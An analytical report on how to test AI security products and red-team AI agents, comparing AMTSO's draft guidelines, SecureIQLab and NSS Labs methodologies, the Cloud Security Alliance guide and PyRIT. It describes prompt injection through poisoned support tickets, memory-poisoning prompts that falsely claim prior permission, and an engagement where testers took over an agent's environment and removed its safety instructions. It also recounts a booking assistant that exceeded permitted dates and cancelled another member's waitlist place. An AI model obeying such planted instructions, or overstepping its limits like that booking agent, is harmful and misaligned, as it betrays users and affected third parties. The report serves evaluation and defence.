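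Approval prompts can also distort the scores. Suppose a product asks for approval before every email, and the tester counts each request as prevention. The product would then be credited with preventing every leak by email. It might also be scored as having no false positives, because a request for approval does not necessarily classify the email as malicious. Readers would need a count of the prompts to see how much work the product had created for employees.

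### What the report must contain

At minimum, a report should include:

- the product's name, version, deployment mode, configuration and claimed scope of protection;
- the agent host, model, model version where available, tool configuration and data sources;
- a description of each category of scenario and the number of scenarios in it;
- how the tester selected the scenarios, and whether they came from the tester, public research, participating vendors or other sources;
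- the definitions of detection, prevention, refusal, failure and inconclusive outcomes;
- detection and prevention results for each category, with false positives reported separately;
- known cases in which the model refused without intervention by the product;
- the observed impact on users, such as delay, approval prompts and blocked legitimate work, where the tester measured it;
- any deviations from the published methodology;
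- known limitations of the environment, the instrumentation or the product's integration.

The list omits the number of runs, the number of scenarios that failed baseline validation, the model's sampling settings and the reset procedure. Other parts of the draft ask testers to document the settings and procedures and to explain how they handled variability, but a report could meet the minimum without any of this information. In the invented example, readers might learn that the product prevented 55% of attacks across 40 scenarios without learning that the laboratory had rejected 10 tickets or run the others ten times each.

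Under the draft, testers should keep much more than they publish, including raw prompts, retrieved content, tool definitions, records of tool calls, logs and the output of the test harness. The draft also recommends keeping screenshots or recordings, and logs from the security products. Testers should keep the raw material long enough for vendor review, disputes and, "where appropriate", independent verification. The draft does not set a retention period or give outside researchers a right to see the records.

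Testers have good reason not to publish everything, because criminals could reuse a successful attack. The working group tells testers to handle responsibly any details that would enable an attack. If results could reveal a new attack or a way around a product, the tester should either follow good practice on disclosure and repair before publishing, or redact the results. A second tester may therefore have to ask the first for the exact wording of the attacks.

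### What the tester still decides

In September, AMTSO (2026) announced the approval of the guidelines and said it looked forward to laboratories using them to develop tests. If the adopted version is similar to the draft, each laboratory will still have to make several decisions that can change the result.

One laboratory might run each scenario once and accept any attack that worked without the product. Another might run each scenario 20 times and accept only attacks that worked in at least half of the runs without the product. Both could follow the draft if the first could justify its single run. The second laboratory's attacks would be more reliable, but that laboratory might exclude an attack that works one time in ten, which could still endanger a company that receives thousands of tickets.

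Laboratories also choose how to weight the attacks, and the first version lets them count all scenarios equally, whatever their severity. Suppose that 4 of the 40 tickets in the invented example could expose the whole customer database, and the product missed them in all ten runs. These would be 40 of the 50 missed runs, and the product would still score 55%. A laboratory that gave critical attacks more weight would report a lower score from the same runs.

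The draft also does not specify what the attacker knows about the product or whether the tester may rewrite an attack after the product blocks it.

Finally, AMTSO provides neither standard attack texts nor a reference environment (a ready-made agent with specified tools and data). Two laboratories that agreed on the number of runs, the baseline threshold and the severity criteria would still write different tickets and build different support agents.

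### Reproducible environments and unreproducible scenarios

The draft calls for test environments that are "safe, controlled and reproducible", but also warns that scenarios may be "non-deterministic and unreproducible". These statements are partly compatible, because a second laboratory could rebuild the fictitious company with the same tools, permissions and tickets, and the model might still respond differently. A model that runs on its provider's servers is harder to reconcile with a reproducible environment, because it is part of the environment but neither laboratory controls it.

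The working group recommends combining repeated runs with thorough records. If the first laboratory reports a prevention rate of 55% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and the second gets 53%, the second has reproduced the result reasonably well, even if many individual runs ended differently. A result of 30% would suggest that the laboratories had tested different things.

A reviewer can use full logs to check whether an email was sent, whether the product intervened and whether the laboratory assigned the right outcome. The reviewer can therefore find a scoring mistake without rerunning the test. The logs can't show how the product would perform in another laboratory, but reviewing them may be the only check available after the provider has withdrawn the model.

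Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, proposes continuous independent testing with repeatable evidence, and says research is still needed on what works and what it costs to sustain.

AMTSO lists as a limitation that results may not transfer to another model, release or agent host. The working group wants more pilot testing before it sets stable scoring rules for agents that work alone over long periods, attacks that spread between agents and complex attacks on the tool supply chain. It expects future versions to define how to weight severity and harm to users. Those versions may also map the guidelines to regulatory frameworks, but the group cautions that compliance should not replace tests of actual protection.

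The working group will consider whether it can safely publish standard attacks, data and reference environments. Reference environments would probably improve reproducibility the most, because a laboratory could check its setup against known results before testing a product. Standard attacks would make scores easier to compare, but vendors could tune their products to stop those particular attacks.

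## Two laboratory methodologies: SecureIQLab and NSS Labs

SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, two commercial laboratories in Austin, Texas, published methodologies for testing AI security products in the spring of 2026, before AMTSO had a draft of its guidelines for agents. Both laboratories test products that vendors often call AI firewalls, which inspect an AI model's inputs and outputs and block or change anything that breaks the customer's policy. Some of these products also check an agent's tool calls.

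### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, dated 4 March 2026, contains 32 scenarios. In 24 of them the laboratory attacks the system that the tested product protects, and in the other eight it sends legitimate requests that look suspicious.

| Scenarios | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Input | Direct and indirect prompt injection; attacks in disguised or mixed languages; card numbers in prompts; floods of requests |
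| 9–21 | Output | Leaks of personal data; dangerous commands in the model's output; toxic text; extraction of the system prompt; invented citations |
| 22–24 | Retrieval | Weaknesses in the database from which the model gets documents; hidden instructions or misinformation in those documents |
| 25–32 | False positives | Security training material; attack text quoted for analysis; order numbers that resemble passwords; very long documents |

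The plan lists 18 products that the laboratory may test, from companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, Google and Check Point. SecureIQLab (2026) announced that it was considering up to 20 vendors. The laboratory installs each product in its own isolated environment with the vendor's recommended default settings and no custom tuning. A product that relies on customers to write their own policies may therefore score worse than one with strict defaults, even if both can stop the same attacks. The laboratory uses synthetic or anonymised data and plants markers in it to detect leaks.

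### Few scenarios test what an agent does

SecureIQLab's definition of AI security includes controls on agents' actions, but its test excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP. Only scenario 17, on "excessive agency", deals directly with tools. The product must detect and prevent unsafe plugin executions caused by manipulated model output. Even in this scenario, the laboratory says it is not evaluating the full infrastructure that runs an agent.

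Scenarios 12 and 15 also go beyond text, because they involve operating system commands and database queries that the model writes and other software may run. One of the 24 attack scenarios exercises an agent's tools, or three if we generously include these two. Most of the others concern what enters the model or appears in its answer.

The test setup also suits a chatbot better than an agent. The application sends the user's query and any retrieved documents to the product, which checks them and passes them to the model. The model's response goes back through the product to the application, which displays it to the user.

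The poisoned ticket from the earlier sections would fit scenario 2 or 23, which both cover indirect prompt injection. A product could pass by finding the attacker's instructions in the ticket or by removing customer records from the reply. But the laboratory could run either scenario without giving the model an email tool, and then the test would not show whether the product can stop an agent from emailing the records to an outsider.

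Some scenarios also leave it unclear which part of the system the laboratory is testing. Scenario 14 checks whether "the application" makes web code from the model safe to display, and scenario 15 checks whether database queries are parameterised before they run. The application usually handles both, so a failure might come from the application SecureIQLab built and not from the product.

A later SecureIQLab plan, for firewalls that protect cloud software, goes a little further towards agents by including the security of MCP servers. SecureIQLab expected to publish results by the end of October 2026.

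### How SecureIQLab scores a product

A product scores 100% on an attack if it blocks the attack and logs it in enough detail for an investigation. It scores 75% if it blocks the attack without a useful log, 25% if it only logs the attack, and 0% if it does neither. SecureIQLab says it penalizes silent blocking because a security team with no alert cannot investigate the incident or connect it with other activity.

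This is a sensible reason to value logs, but the combined score can hide a large difference in protection. Suppose SecureIQLab tests two products with 300 attacks each. The first blocks all 300 and logs none, so it scores 75%. The second logs all 300 but blocks only 200, so it also scores 75%, although 100 attacks succeeded. A buyer would need the number of attacks in each category to tell the products apart.

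The four categories don't include model refusal, which AMTSO's draft separates from prevention by the product. The plan also has no step for checking that each attack works with the product switched off. If the product misses a poisoned ticket and the model ignores the instructions, a tester could give 0% because the product did nothing, or 75% because the attack failed and nothing was logged. The first reading fits the definitions better. If this happened with 30 of 100 tickets, the choice would change the product's score by 22.5 percentage points.

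SecureIQLab runs each test case for "multiple iterations" but does not say how many. It names no model, saying only that it will deploy one or more applications that use an LLM. It weights the results by risk and by relevance to large organisations, but does not publish the weights or set a pass mark. For most scenarios, the plan contains only a name and a one-sentence objective, and SecureIQLab tells readers to contact it for details. A second tester could write a new ticket for scenario 2 but could not know whether it was as difficult as SecureIQLab's.

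The laboratory scores six operational categories separately: deployment, policy management, integration with other software, incident response, threat hunting and administration. It uses the same four percentages, but these scores require more judgement. For example, a product that needs "minimal code changes" to deploy can get 100%, while one that needs "moderate" changes gets 75%, and the plan doesn't define the boundary between the two.

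The attacks may change during testing. The plan refers to predefined test cases, which the laboratory runs with scripts and human red-teamers. However, SecureIQLab (2026) announced that its SOCx platform would run the programme with AI agents that generate and adapt attacks and learn from each engagement. Attacks that adapt are more realistic, but if the agents learn from the first product they test, the last product may face a harder test. The plan isolates vendors' environments to prevent "shared learning effects", but does not specify whether this applies to the attacking agents.

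SecureIQLab keeps an audit trail of each test, so another tester with access to it might be able to replay the recorded attacks. But the replayed attacks would not adapt to a different product's responses, so they would be a weaker test of that product.

### NSS Labs' eight dimensions

NSS Labs (2026) released its methodology for "AI Protection Systems" on 28 April. It evaluates products on eight dimensions:

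- resistance to prompt injection;
- prevention of data exfiltration;
- resilience of the system;
- accuracy of policy enforcement;
- security of agents and their tool calls;
- observability and auditability, meaning how well the customer can see and check what happened;
- performance and scalability;
- integration with different models.

The last was a late addition. The methodology had seven dimensions in March, when NSS Labs (2026) announced the testing company Keysight as its lead partner.

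NSS Labs devotes one of its eight dimensions to agents, giving them more prominence than SecureIQLab does. It has not announced how it divides the attacks or the score among the dimensions, so agents may not account for an eighth of either. The laboratory says it runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations, including misuse of tools. But if a tester rewrites each of ten poisoned tickets 1,000 times, the resulting 10,000 attacks still contain only ten basic ideas. A product that recognises those ideas might stop nearly all of these attacks and still miss one based on an eleventh.

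NSS Labs describes AI Protection Systems as products that operate outside the model, application or agent they protect, a narrower definition than AMTSO's.

NSS Labs tests each product on the features its vendor has publicly documented, and does not aim to declare a single winner. Testing products on different features makes their overall scores hard to compare, as does AMTSO's rule on claimed scope. Suppose one product claims only to stop prompt injection and blocks 95% of those attacks, while a second blocks 95% of them and 60% of attempts to misuse tools. The second gives more protection, but its simple average would be 77.5%, compared with 95% for the first. A vendor could also raise its average by no longer advertising a weak feature. Readers should therefore compare products one dimension at a time.

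Vendors helped shape the methodology. NSS Labs says in *AI Security Is Moving Fast. Evaluation Isn't. That's a Problem* that it worked with "the major players" in the market to define the test. It also invited comments from vendors and their customers until 15 May. Vendors know how their products fit into real systems, but those that joined early may have learned more about the test than their competitors.

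The table compares SecureIQLab's plan with what NSS Labs has published in its announcements and summary.

| What a second tester needs | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | AI firewalls and similar products, but not standalone agent or MCP firewalls | Products outside the model, application or agent |
| Attacks | 24 scenarios, with details on request | Broad types of attack and an approximate number of variations |
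| Model and version | Not specified | Not specified |
| Attacker's effort | Scripts, AI agents and human red-teamers, with no limit on attempts | Many variations of each attack, with no limit on attempts |
| Definition of success | Four outcomes that combine blocking and logging | Not specified |
| Runs of each attack | "Multiple" | Not specified |
| Weights | Based on risk and relevance, without figures | Not specified |
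| Pass mark | None | Not specified |
| Report | One for each vendor, and a comparison | Results for the features each product supports |

NSS Labs (2026) refers readers to version 1.07 of the full methodology, which may specify some of the choices missing from the NSS Labs column, so these gaps do not show that the laboratory left the choices open. The gaps for SecureIQLab are in the plan itself.

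### Results so far

SecureIQLab planned to begin testing on 18 May, open its dispute period on 22 June and publish on 20 July, shortly before the Black Hat security conference. It allowed for delays if vendors needed time to take part or to fix flaws. NSS Labs promised final reports later in 2026, and its *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* says testing has already begun. No results from either programme have come to light, nor have any disputes with vendors over them.

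The closest published results come from a different SecureIQLab programme, which tested 12 products that protect web applications. Each product received the same 1,608 attacks and 1,487 legitimate requests, including some aimed at applications that use an LLM. Nine products scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. SecureIQLab left the LLM security results out of the overall scores.

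Nine of the 12 products got full marks, so the test cannot rank those nine, and the attacks may have been too easy. The announcement also doesn't give the number of prompt injection attacks, so readers can't judge how much a perfect score means.

Only 35 of the legitimate requests were for LLM applications. A product that wrongly blocked 5% of such requests would have about a 17% chance of blocking none of the 35. Four products had no false positives on the other 1,452 requests, while the worst had 275 (18.9%). These results show that protection can vary widely between products, but they are not evidence of how well any product protects an agent.

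### What AMTSO compliance certifies

SecureIQLab describes its AI security test as compliant with AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard, which covers how a laboratory announces and conducts a test. The standard requires public notice and a public test plan, and includes a commentary phase in which vendors can respond. Compliance does not mean that AMTSO has approved the attacks. The standard is also separate from the agent guidelines, which AMTSO adopted six months after the date of SecureIQLab's plan.

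AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a public listing for the test, records that SecureIQLab gave notice on 23 March and began on 4 April. In the plan, the laboratory's David Ellis attests that it will treat all products fairly and equally, and will disclose its funding, material conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the test. His attestation gives the wrong test number, TP158 instead of the listing's TP193.

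These commitments help vendors prepare and help readers spot conflicts of interest. None of them sets a minimum number of attacks, requires repeated runs or requires a check that the attacks are realistic. A laboratory could probably keep all these commitments while using 24 trivial attacks, as long as it used them on every product. SecureIQLab also states that it is solely responsible for the plan's content.

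Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results with evidence. SecureIQLab retests only where it confirms a configuration error, applies any scoring adjustment to all vendors and makes the final decision. A vendor can ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute period ends, so it may already have seen its results. But the laboratory considers only requests arguing that the product is out of scope, that it is not generally available, or that publication would not serve the public interest. If a vendor withdraws after testing, the report lists its product as "Tested, not published".

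SecureIQLab pays for the test and says that vendors' participation does not affect the scores. It also sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with good results are the most likely to buy this right, so the laboratory has some financial interest in many products doing well.

### Secret or published attacks

NSS Labs does not show vendors all of its test cases in advance. If a laboratory published 50 poisoned tickets before a test, a vendor could write a rule for each of them. Its product would then score 100% but might still miss other poisoned tickets, which are the ones a customer would need it to catch.

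If the tickets are secret, another laboratory can't repeat the test, and readers can't tell whether the attacks were crude or skilful. A vendor also needs some detail about the attacks its product missed to dispute them. It can then use that detail to tune the product, so the laboratory needs new attacks for the next round. If the product's score then rises from 70% to 80%, the product may have improved or the new attacks may have been easier.

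A laboratory can publish useful information without publishing the attacks. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), a test of a conventional security product, gives the product's exact version and the number of attacks, although the laboratory did not disclose the attacks to the vendor in advance. It reports that the product blocked 311 of 317 exploits, or 99.05%. But 311 of 317 is 98.1%, and 314 of 317 would be 99.05%, so the count is probably a slip. Readers can notice this discrepancy because NSS Labs published the counts as well as the percentage.

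Independent reviewers can check a test's evidence as well as its arithmetic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026), the British laboratory SE Labs is letting analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence from its new PIVOT test before publication. PIVOT imitates known hacking groups and does not test the security of AI agents, but the same arrangement could work for tests that use poisoned tickets. Reviewers could find a badly scored run or an unrealistic attack without revealing the test's contents to vendors. Their review would not be a replication, because they would rely on the first laboratory's runs.

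A laboratory could also publish some of its attacks, for example 200 tickets, and keep 800 similar ones secret. Other testers could use the published tickets to check their setup. A product that stopped 95% of the published tickets but only 70% of the secret ones would probably have been tuned to the test. The laboratory could publish the secret tickets after it stopped using them, although criminals might still be able to use some.

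For a test meant to guide buyers, it seems best to keep most of the attacks secret beforehand and let independent reviewers see them afterwards. Testers should still disclose the number of runs, the model's version and the scoring weights, since none of these would help a vendor write a rule against a particular ticket.

Laboratories also need products to test, and vendors may avoid a test they expect to do badly on. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations of security products for large organisations fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that his team might have made the latest test too hard. SecureIQLab's plan reduces this problem by letting the laboratory buy a product if its vendor does not volunteer.

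### Testing continuously

A published score can soon become outdated. In December 2026, Liles proposed continuous independent testing, partly because AI is reducing the skill and effort needed for an attack. He wants testers to assess products in environments that resemble customers' own, check whether fixes work, and measure how quickly defences respond to an attack and contain it.

His proposal combines adaptive testing with repeatable evidence, which are hard to get from one set of attacks. Suppose a laboratory sends the same 50 poisoned tickets to an agent every week, and the prevention rate falls from 80% to 60% after a model update. The fixed tickets make the change easy to see, but vendors will eventually learn to block them. If the laboratory rewrites the tickets each week, vendors can't tune to them as easily, but a lower score might only mean that the new tickets are harder to block.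 A laboratory would probably need both sets and should report their scores separately.

Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products that outside laboratories test. Ciminnisi explains in *Ryan Liles, master of technical diplomacy* that Liles works between Cisco's product teams and those laboratories. He therefore knows the process well, but his employer has an interest in how the tests work. Laboratories have a commercial interest too, and NSS Labs already markets "Continuous Control Validation".

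Continuous testing could also require many runs. If a laboratory ran 40 tickets ten times each against the 18 products on SecureIQLab's list, one round would take 7,200 runs, and weekly rounds would take 374,400 runs a year. Testing legitimate requests and writing new attacks would add to this work.

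## The Cloud Security Alliance's red teaming guide for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) tells testers how to attack an AI agent, rather than how to test a product that protects one. In the support example, a red team following the guide would look for ways to make the agent leak, and for anything else an attacker could do with it, whereas a laboratory following AMTSO's guidelines would measure how many leaks the security product prevented.

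The alliance, an industry body, released the guide on 28 May 2025 with the AI Exchange, an AI security project of the software security organisation OWASP. The guide began as an internal research project at DistributedApps.ai. Huang (2025), the lead author, then expanded it with dozens of contributors. It is for experienced red teamers, penetration testers and agent developers who already know general security testing. It concentrates on what happens when a weak model can act through tools, so it excludes tests of a model in isolation.

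### Twelve categories of attack

The guide divides its tests into twelve categories. Each category has an objective, a list of steps and a short description of the findings and records the team hands over.

| Category | What the team tests | Deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization and control hijacking | Whether an outsider can command the agent, and whether the agent can gain or keep permissions it should not have | Weaknesses in authorization; logs of failed boundaries; advice on managing roles |
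| 2. Checker out of the loop | Whether the people or software supervising the agent still get alerts when it exceeds a limit | Examples of failed alerts; recommended alert thresholds; advice on failsafes |
| 3. Critical system interaction | Whether unsafe commands can pass through the agent to machinery, connected devices or infrastructure | Findings on breaches; logs of unsafe interactions |
| 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether ambiguous or malicious instructions change the task the agent carries out | Weaknesses in goal integrity; advice on validating instructions |
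| 5. Hallucination exploitation | Whether an attacker can provoke false outputs that lead to bad decisions | Effects of false outputs; logs of attempts; ways to improve accuracy |
| 6. Impact chain and blast radius | How far the damage spreads from one compromised agent | Findings on propagation; logs of chain reactions; advice on containment |
| 7. Knowledge base poisoning | Whether bad data in training, outside sources or internal storage changes the agent's decisions | Compromised decisions; logs of attacks; ways to protect the data |
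| 8. Memory and context manipulation | Whether false information persists in memory, and whether data leaks between sessions | Findings on session isolation; logs of attempts; improvements to context retention |
| 9. Multi-agent exploitation | Whether an attacker can abuse the messages and trust between agents | Weaknesses in communication and trust; ways to enforce boundaries |
| 10. Resource and service exhaustion | Whether an attacker can overload the agent or run up its costs | Stress-test logs; findings on resource management; advice on fallbacks |
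| 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether tampered code, plugins or services can reach the agent | Compromised components; improvements to deployment |
| 12. Untraceability | Whether investigators can trace an action to the agent and person responsible | Gaps in traceability; logs of evasion attempts; advice on logging |

Besides prompt injection, the list includes ordinary failures of alerts, permissions and logs. The categories overlap. For example, the poisoned ticket fits category 4 when it redirects the agent, and category 8 if the agent saves the attacker's instructions for later.

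### Preparation, execution, analysis and reporting

Huang et al. propose four phases of testing. During preparation, the team defines its scenarios, sets up a protected environment, and prepares tools and scripts. During execution, it runs the tests step by step, records observations as they happen, and captures logs and metrics. In the third phase, it analyses the results to identify vulnerabilities and their potential impact, and ranks the findings by severity. In the last phase, it writes a detailed report on each test, proposes fixes, and summarises the findings for stakeholders.

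The guide gives little help with the last two phases. The team is supposed to rank its findings and propose fixes, but risk prioritisation and detailed remediation plans are outside the guide's scope. A team that finds both a leak of 50 customer records and a way to take over an administrator's account needs its own method for deciding which is worse.

Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reported that each threat area includes "metrics for evaluation". But Huang treats specific metrics as "beyond the scope" of the guide and encourages testers to agree on their own set. He suggests four: the time to detect and block unauthorised access, successful exploits as a percentage of attempts, the time to contain a vulnerability, and the number of undetected malicious actions.

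### Testing the agent's memory

The guide's eighth category is an example of how much a second team could repeat from the text. Its objective is to find weaknesses in how an agent stores information, carries it from one task to another and keeps sessions separate.

The category contains seven tests. For six of them, the table gives one step and the choices the team still has to make.

| Step | What the team has to decide |
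|---|---|
| Enter sensitive information in one session and try to get it from another | The information, the wording of the request and the number of sessions |
| Reset the agent's context and immediately attempt a restricted operation | Which operation to attempt |
| End a session and verify that its memory is cleared | How to inspect the memory |
| Put misleading information in the agent's memory and give it follow-up tasks | The wording, the way into memory, the follow-up tasks and the delay |
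| Split a sensitive operation into steps across several sessions | How to divide it |
| Flood the agent with data and observe how it behaves | The amount of data and which safeguards to check |

A second team could carry out the first three steps more or less as written. If one customer's invented card number appears in another customer's session, both teams will probably agree that the agent failed. The teams may need access to the agent's internal storage for the third step, because a commercial assistant could appear to forget something it still stores.

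The memory poisoning test depends more on the tester's skill. A crude note telling the agent to ignore its rules might fail, while one written like an ordinary customer preference might work. Testers also have to decide what counts as success, because the guide only tells them to observe how the planted information influences the agent.

The expected deliverables for this category are findings on session isolation, logs of manipulation attempts and improvements to context retention. No metric is specific to memory. Huang's closest general suggestion is the percentage of exploits that succeed, which the team could calculate only after defining what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

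The tests in the authorization category are somewhat easier to repeat. The category names common software for sending commands to the agent's interface and includes 12 of the guide's 15 example prompts; the other three are in the multi-agent category. A second team could reuse all 15 word for word, but most are blunt requests to skip approval or misuse permissions. They can be used to check that an agent has basic safeguards, but an agent that refuses all of them could still follow a well-disguised instruction.

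### What the guide leaves open

The guide sets no number of attempts for a test, no threshold for passing, no severity scale and no report template. The nearest thing to a sample size is a suggestion to generate thousands of similar inputs for one of the hallucination tests. The guide also has no instruction to record the model's version or sampling settings.

These gaps can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a particular false memory makes the support agent leak records in 5% of attempts. A team that tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing no leak, compared with 5% for a team that tries it 60 times. Both teams could follow the guide, yet the first could report that the agent resisted the attack and the second that it was vulnerable.

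A repeatable test needs seven things. The guide specifies one of them, the object tested, and outlines another, the attack set. It leaves most of the others to the tester. This is a bigger problem for a buyer comparing two agents than for a company that wants to find and fix weaknesses in its own. Huang recognises the gap and lists standard metrics and benchmarks as a priority for future work.

### Automating the guide with PyRIT

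A software tool could make some of the tests more consistent by sending the same prompts and scoring the answers by the same rule. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), another joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, examines whether PyRIT can do this. PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teaming generative AI. Microsoft is one of five companies that the 2025 guide acknowledges as "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors", although the study criticizes the tool in several places.

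A PyRIT test starts with a dataset of prompts. A component called an orchestrator sends them to the target, usually a model, and can write follow-up prompts based on the answers. A scorer, which may be another model, classifies each answer, for example as a refusal, and PyRIT logs the whole exchange. The alliance set up PyRIT to test GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The table summarises the study's ratings for tests specific to agents.

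| Test | Support in PyRIT | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role escalation | Yes | Prompts can claim new permissions, and a scorer can check for refusals |
| Memory poisoning | Yes, at the level of prompts | PyRIT can run long conversations, but analyses only the model's answers |
| Goal manipulation | Yes | An orchestrator can change the objective gradually |
| Tool misuse | Partial | PyRIT can score what the model writes about using a tool, but can't observe the tool call |
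| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial | PyRIT has no built-in way to detect gradual changes in behaviour |
| Changes in the agent's state | No | PyRIT sees the model's answers, not the agent's internal state |
| Coordination between agents | No | PyRIT tests one target at a time |

These tests do not exactly match the guide's twelve categories. The alliance lists hallucination exploitation and supply chain attacks as additional tests to consider. It gives no separate rating for several other categories, including resource exhaustion and untraceability.

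PyRIT's main limitation is that it tests how a model responds to text and does not run or control a real agent. If the support agent replies "I can't send customer records" but sends them anyway, PyRIT could score the reply as a refusal. If the reply states that an email was sent but the model has no email tool, PyRIT could record a leak that never happened. To catch either error, the tester would have to connect PyRIT to the agent's records of tool calls.

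Even the supported tests may cover only part of the attack they are named after. For memory poisoning, the study includes a plan with 20 prompts, most of which falsely claim that someone previously gave the model permission or changed its rules. The plan allows one message per prompt. It tests whether the model accepts a false claim about its history, but it doesn't save anything to long-term memory or start a later session. The guide's own test does both. A model could refuse all 20 prompts and still follow an instruction that the support agent had saved from a ticket a week earlier.

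The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that PyRIT automates at least 95% of core red teaming, 80% of prompt-level agent testing and 40% of system-level testing. The Alliance does not explain how it calculated these percentages, so other evaluators cannot check them. The ratings in the table are more useful because each comes with a reason.

The plan sets a threshold, which the 2025 guide lacked. It predicts that a well-guarded model will refuse more than 95% of the prompts. With only 20 prompts, a model has to refuse every one to meet this standard, because a single failure is 5% of the set. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence. If the prompts were a random sample of possible attacks, a model that refused all 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, using a 95% confidence limit.

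This weakens the alliance's claim that the plan will produce "statistically significant data". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which examines how much a single evaluation can show when failures are rare, cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide uncertainty intervals and unreliable comparisons. The PyRIT plan also includes sample results, such as 18 refusals out of 20 for memory poisoning. These are probably illustrations rather than measurements, because they appear under the heading "Expected Output Format" and the plan's next step is to run the tests.

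A smaller problem is that the plan calls for separate counts of refusals, compliance and ambiguous answers, but its scorer outputs only "yes" or "no" for whether the model refused. A tester would need another scorer, or a person, to identify the ambiguous answers. Two teams that handled these differently could report different success rates from the same log.

PyRIT would still make a test easier to repeat. It logs each conversation and can replay the prompts. The study rates exact reproduction as possible, which is true of the prompts, but a hosted model may have changed since the first test. When PyRIT adapts its attacks, another model writes the follow-up prompts, so a new test may also produce a different conversation. A second team would need the log, the versions of the attacking and scoring models, and their settings.

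PyRIT also still requires skilled testers. It has no official library of attack patterns, and users have to choose which models write the attacks and judge the answers. Some models refuse to write attacks, and the others vary in quality. The study therefore recommends that a security professional direct the work and investigate what PyRIT finds. It also recommends adding connections to agent frameworks, tests of lasting memory and tests of several agents working together.

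### A published engagement

Red teams rarely have to limit themselves to tests that a tool can automate. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes how the law firm ZwillGen attacks complete agents. The firm published it in July and revised it in August. The July version, which Mondaq republished, describes one assessment of a consumer assistant that handles everyday personal and business tasks.

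The testers used only the chat interface open to any customer to gain control of the environment the agent ran in and remove its written safety instructions. They also showed that an attacker might be able to reach other users. The agent did much of the work itself because its developers had configured it to be resourceful and to act without asking permission.

This outcome would fall under several of the guide's categories, including authorization, goal manipulation and blast radius. A team that tested each category separately might record moderate weaknesses without noticing that an attacker could combine them.

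ZwillGen says its reports describe for clients what a realistic attacker could achieve, how the agent contributed, which users or systems the attack could affect, and which controls failed to prevent or detect it. The firm keeps prompts, the agent's plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes and screenshots so that others can reproduce and evaluate each finding. This is more specific than the guide's list of deliverables.

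The reports also rate the severity of each finding and separate ordinary security flaws from unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the system coordinates its parts, and risky product design. These categories help the client decide who should fix each problem. For example, engineers can repair a vulnerable server, but an approval screen that hides the consequences of an action needs a new design. As a law firm, ZwillGen also links the findings to legal questions, such as whether the product matches the company's statements about its security.

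One successful attack proves that a route existed in that product at that time, but the published account doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the route worked. Some findings were plans rather than completed attacks. The agent wrote instructions for going further into its own environment, and the testers counted this as a finding without carrying them out. A team that counted only verified harm would have reported fewer findings.

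The case also provides little evidence of how common such weaknesses are. ZwillGen does not name the product, and it may have chosen this assessment because the result was striking. The August version describes patterns across "several" systems but does not include the number tested or the number with each weakness. The firm also offers this kind of testing to clients, so it benefits when readers believe agents need it. The finding may still be correct, but readers can't check it without the evidence the client received.

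### Open-ended red teaming and fixed tests

ZwillGen argues that some tests should not prescribe the attack path. Its testers give the agent an objective within agreed limits, withhold some of the steps for reaching it and block some of the obvious approaches. They then watch whether the agent asks for help, stops at the limit of its authority or looks for a way around that limit.

This can reveal chains of steps that nobody would have thought to put in a fixed test. ZwillGen recounts a news story about a gym member in Australia who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The agent found a way to book beyond the permitted dates. When another class was full, it cancelled someone else's place on the waiting list, which moved its own user up. Each action used a function of the booking system. No attacker was involved, so a test made up of poisoned messages would have missed the problem.

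Open-ended testing also suits agents because their tools differ so much. A test set for support agents can include tickets and customer records, but it can't cover every tool a particular company has connected. A red team can start with the tools it finds and explore what they do together.

The main objection is that results from different teams are hard to compare. Suppose two red teams each spend two weeks attacking a different support agent, and one finds four serious weaknesses while the other finds one. The first agent may be less secure, or its testers may have been more skilful, had more access or counted related weaknesses separately.

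Turning the results into attack success rates does not solve this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to set out when such rates can be compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reports their conclusion that red teaming rarely meets these conditions, but notes that their analysis does not identify which gaps more data would close. In the example of the two support agents, more runs would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for a difference in how skilfully the teams wrote their attacks.

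Reports can also organise their findings differently. A paper by the consulting firm Milliman describes red teaming in which the security company DeepKeep attacked an internally developed agent. The paper arranges the risks by OWASP's separate top ten list for agents, while ZwillGen groups its findings by recurring design failures. Both found that guardrails could fail, but a reader could not tell from this which agent was safer.

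A fixed test makes results easier to compare. AgentDojo, a benchmark Huang lists among the available tools, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. However, developers can tune an agent to resist those particular attacks.

A company can use open-ended testing to find an attack and a fixed test to measure it. Suppose a red team discovers that a poisoned ticket can leave a note in the support agent's memory, which later causes a billing agent to reveal payment records. The team can save the exact ticket, starting memory, permissions and model settings, then repeat the attack 50 times. If the attack works in 20 of 50 runs before the company repairs the agent and in none of 50 afterwards, the repair has probably made this attack much less likely to succeed. The company would still need another open-ended test to learn whether an attacker could reach the payment records by a different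 route.

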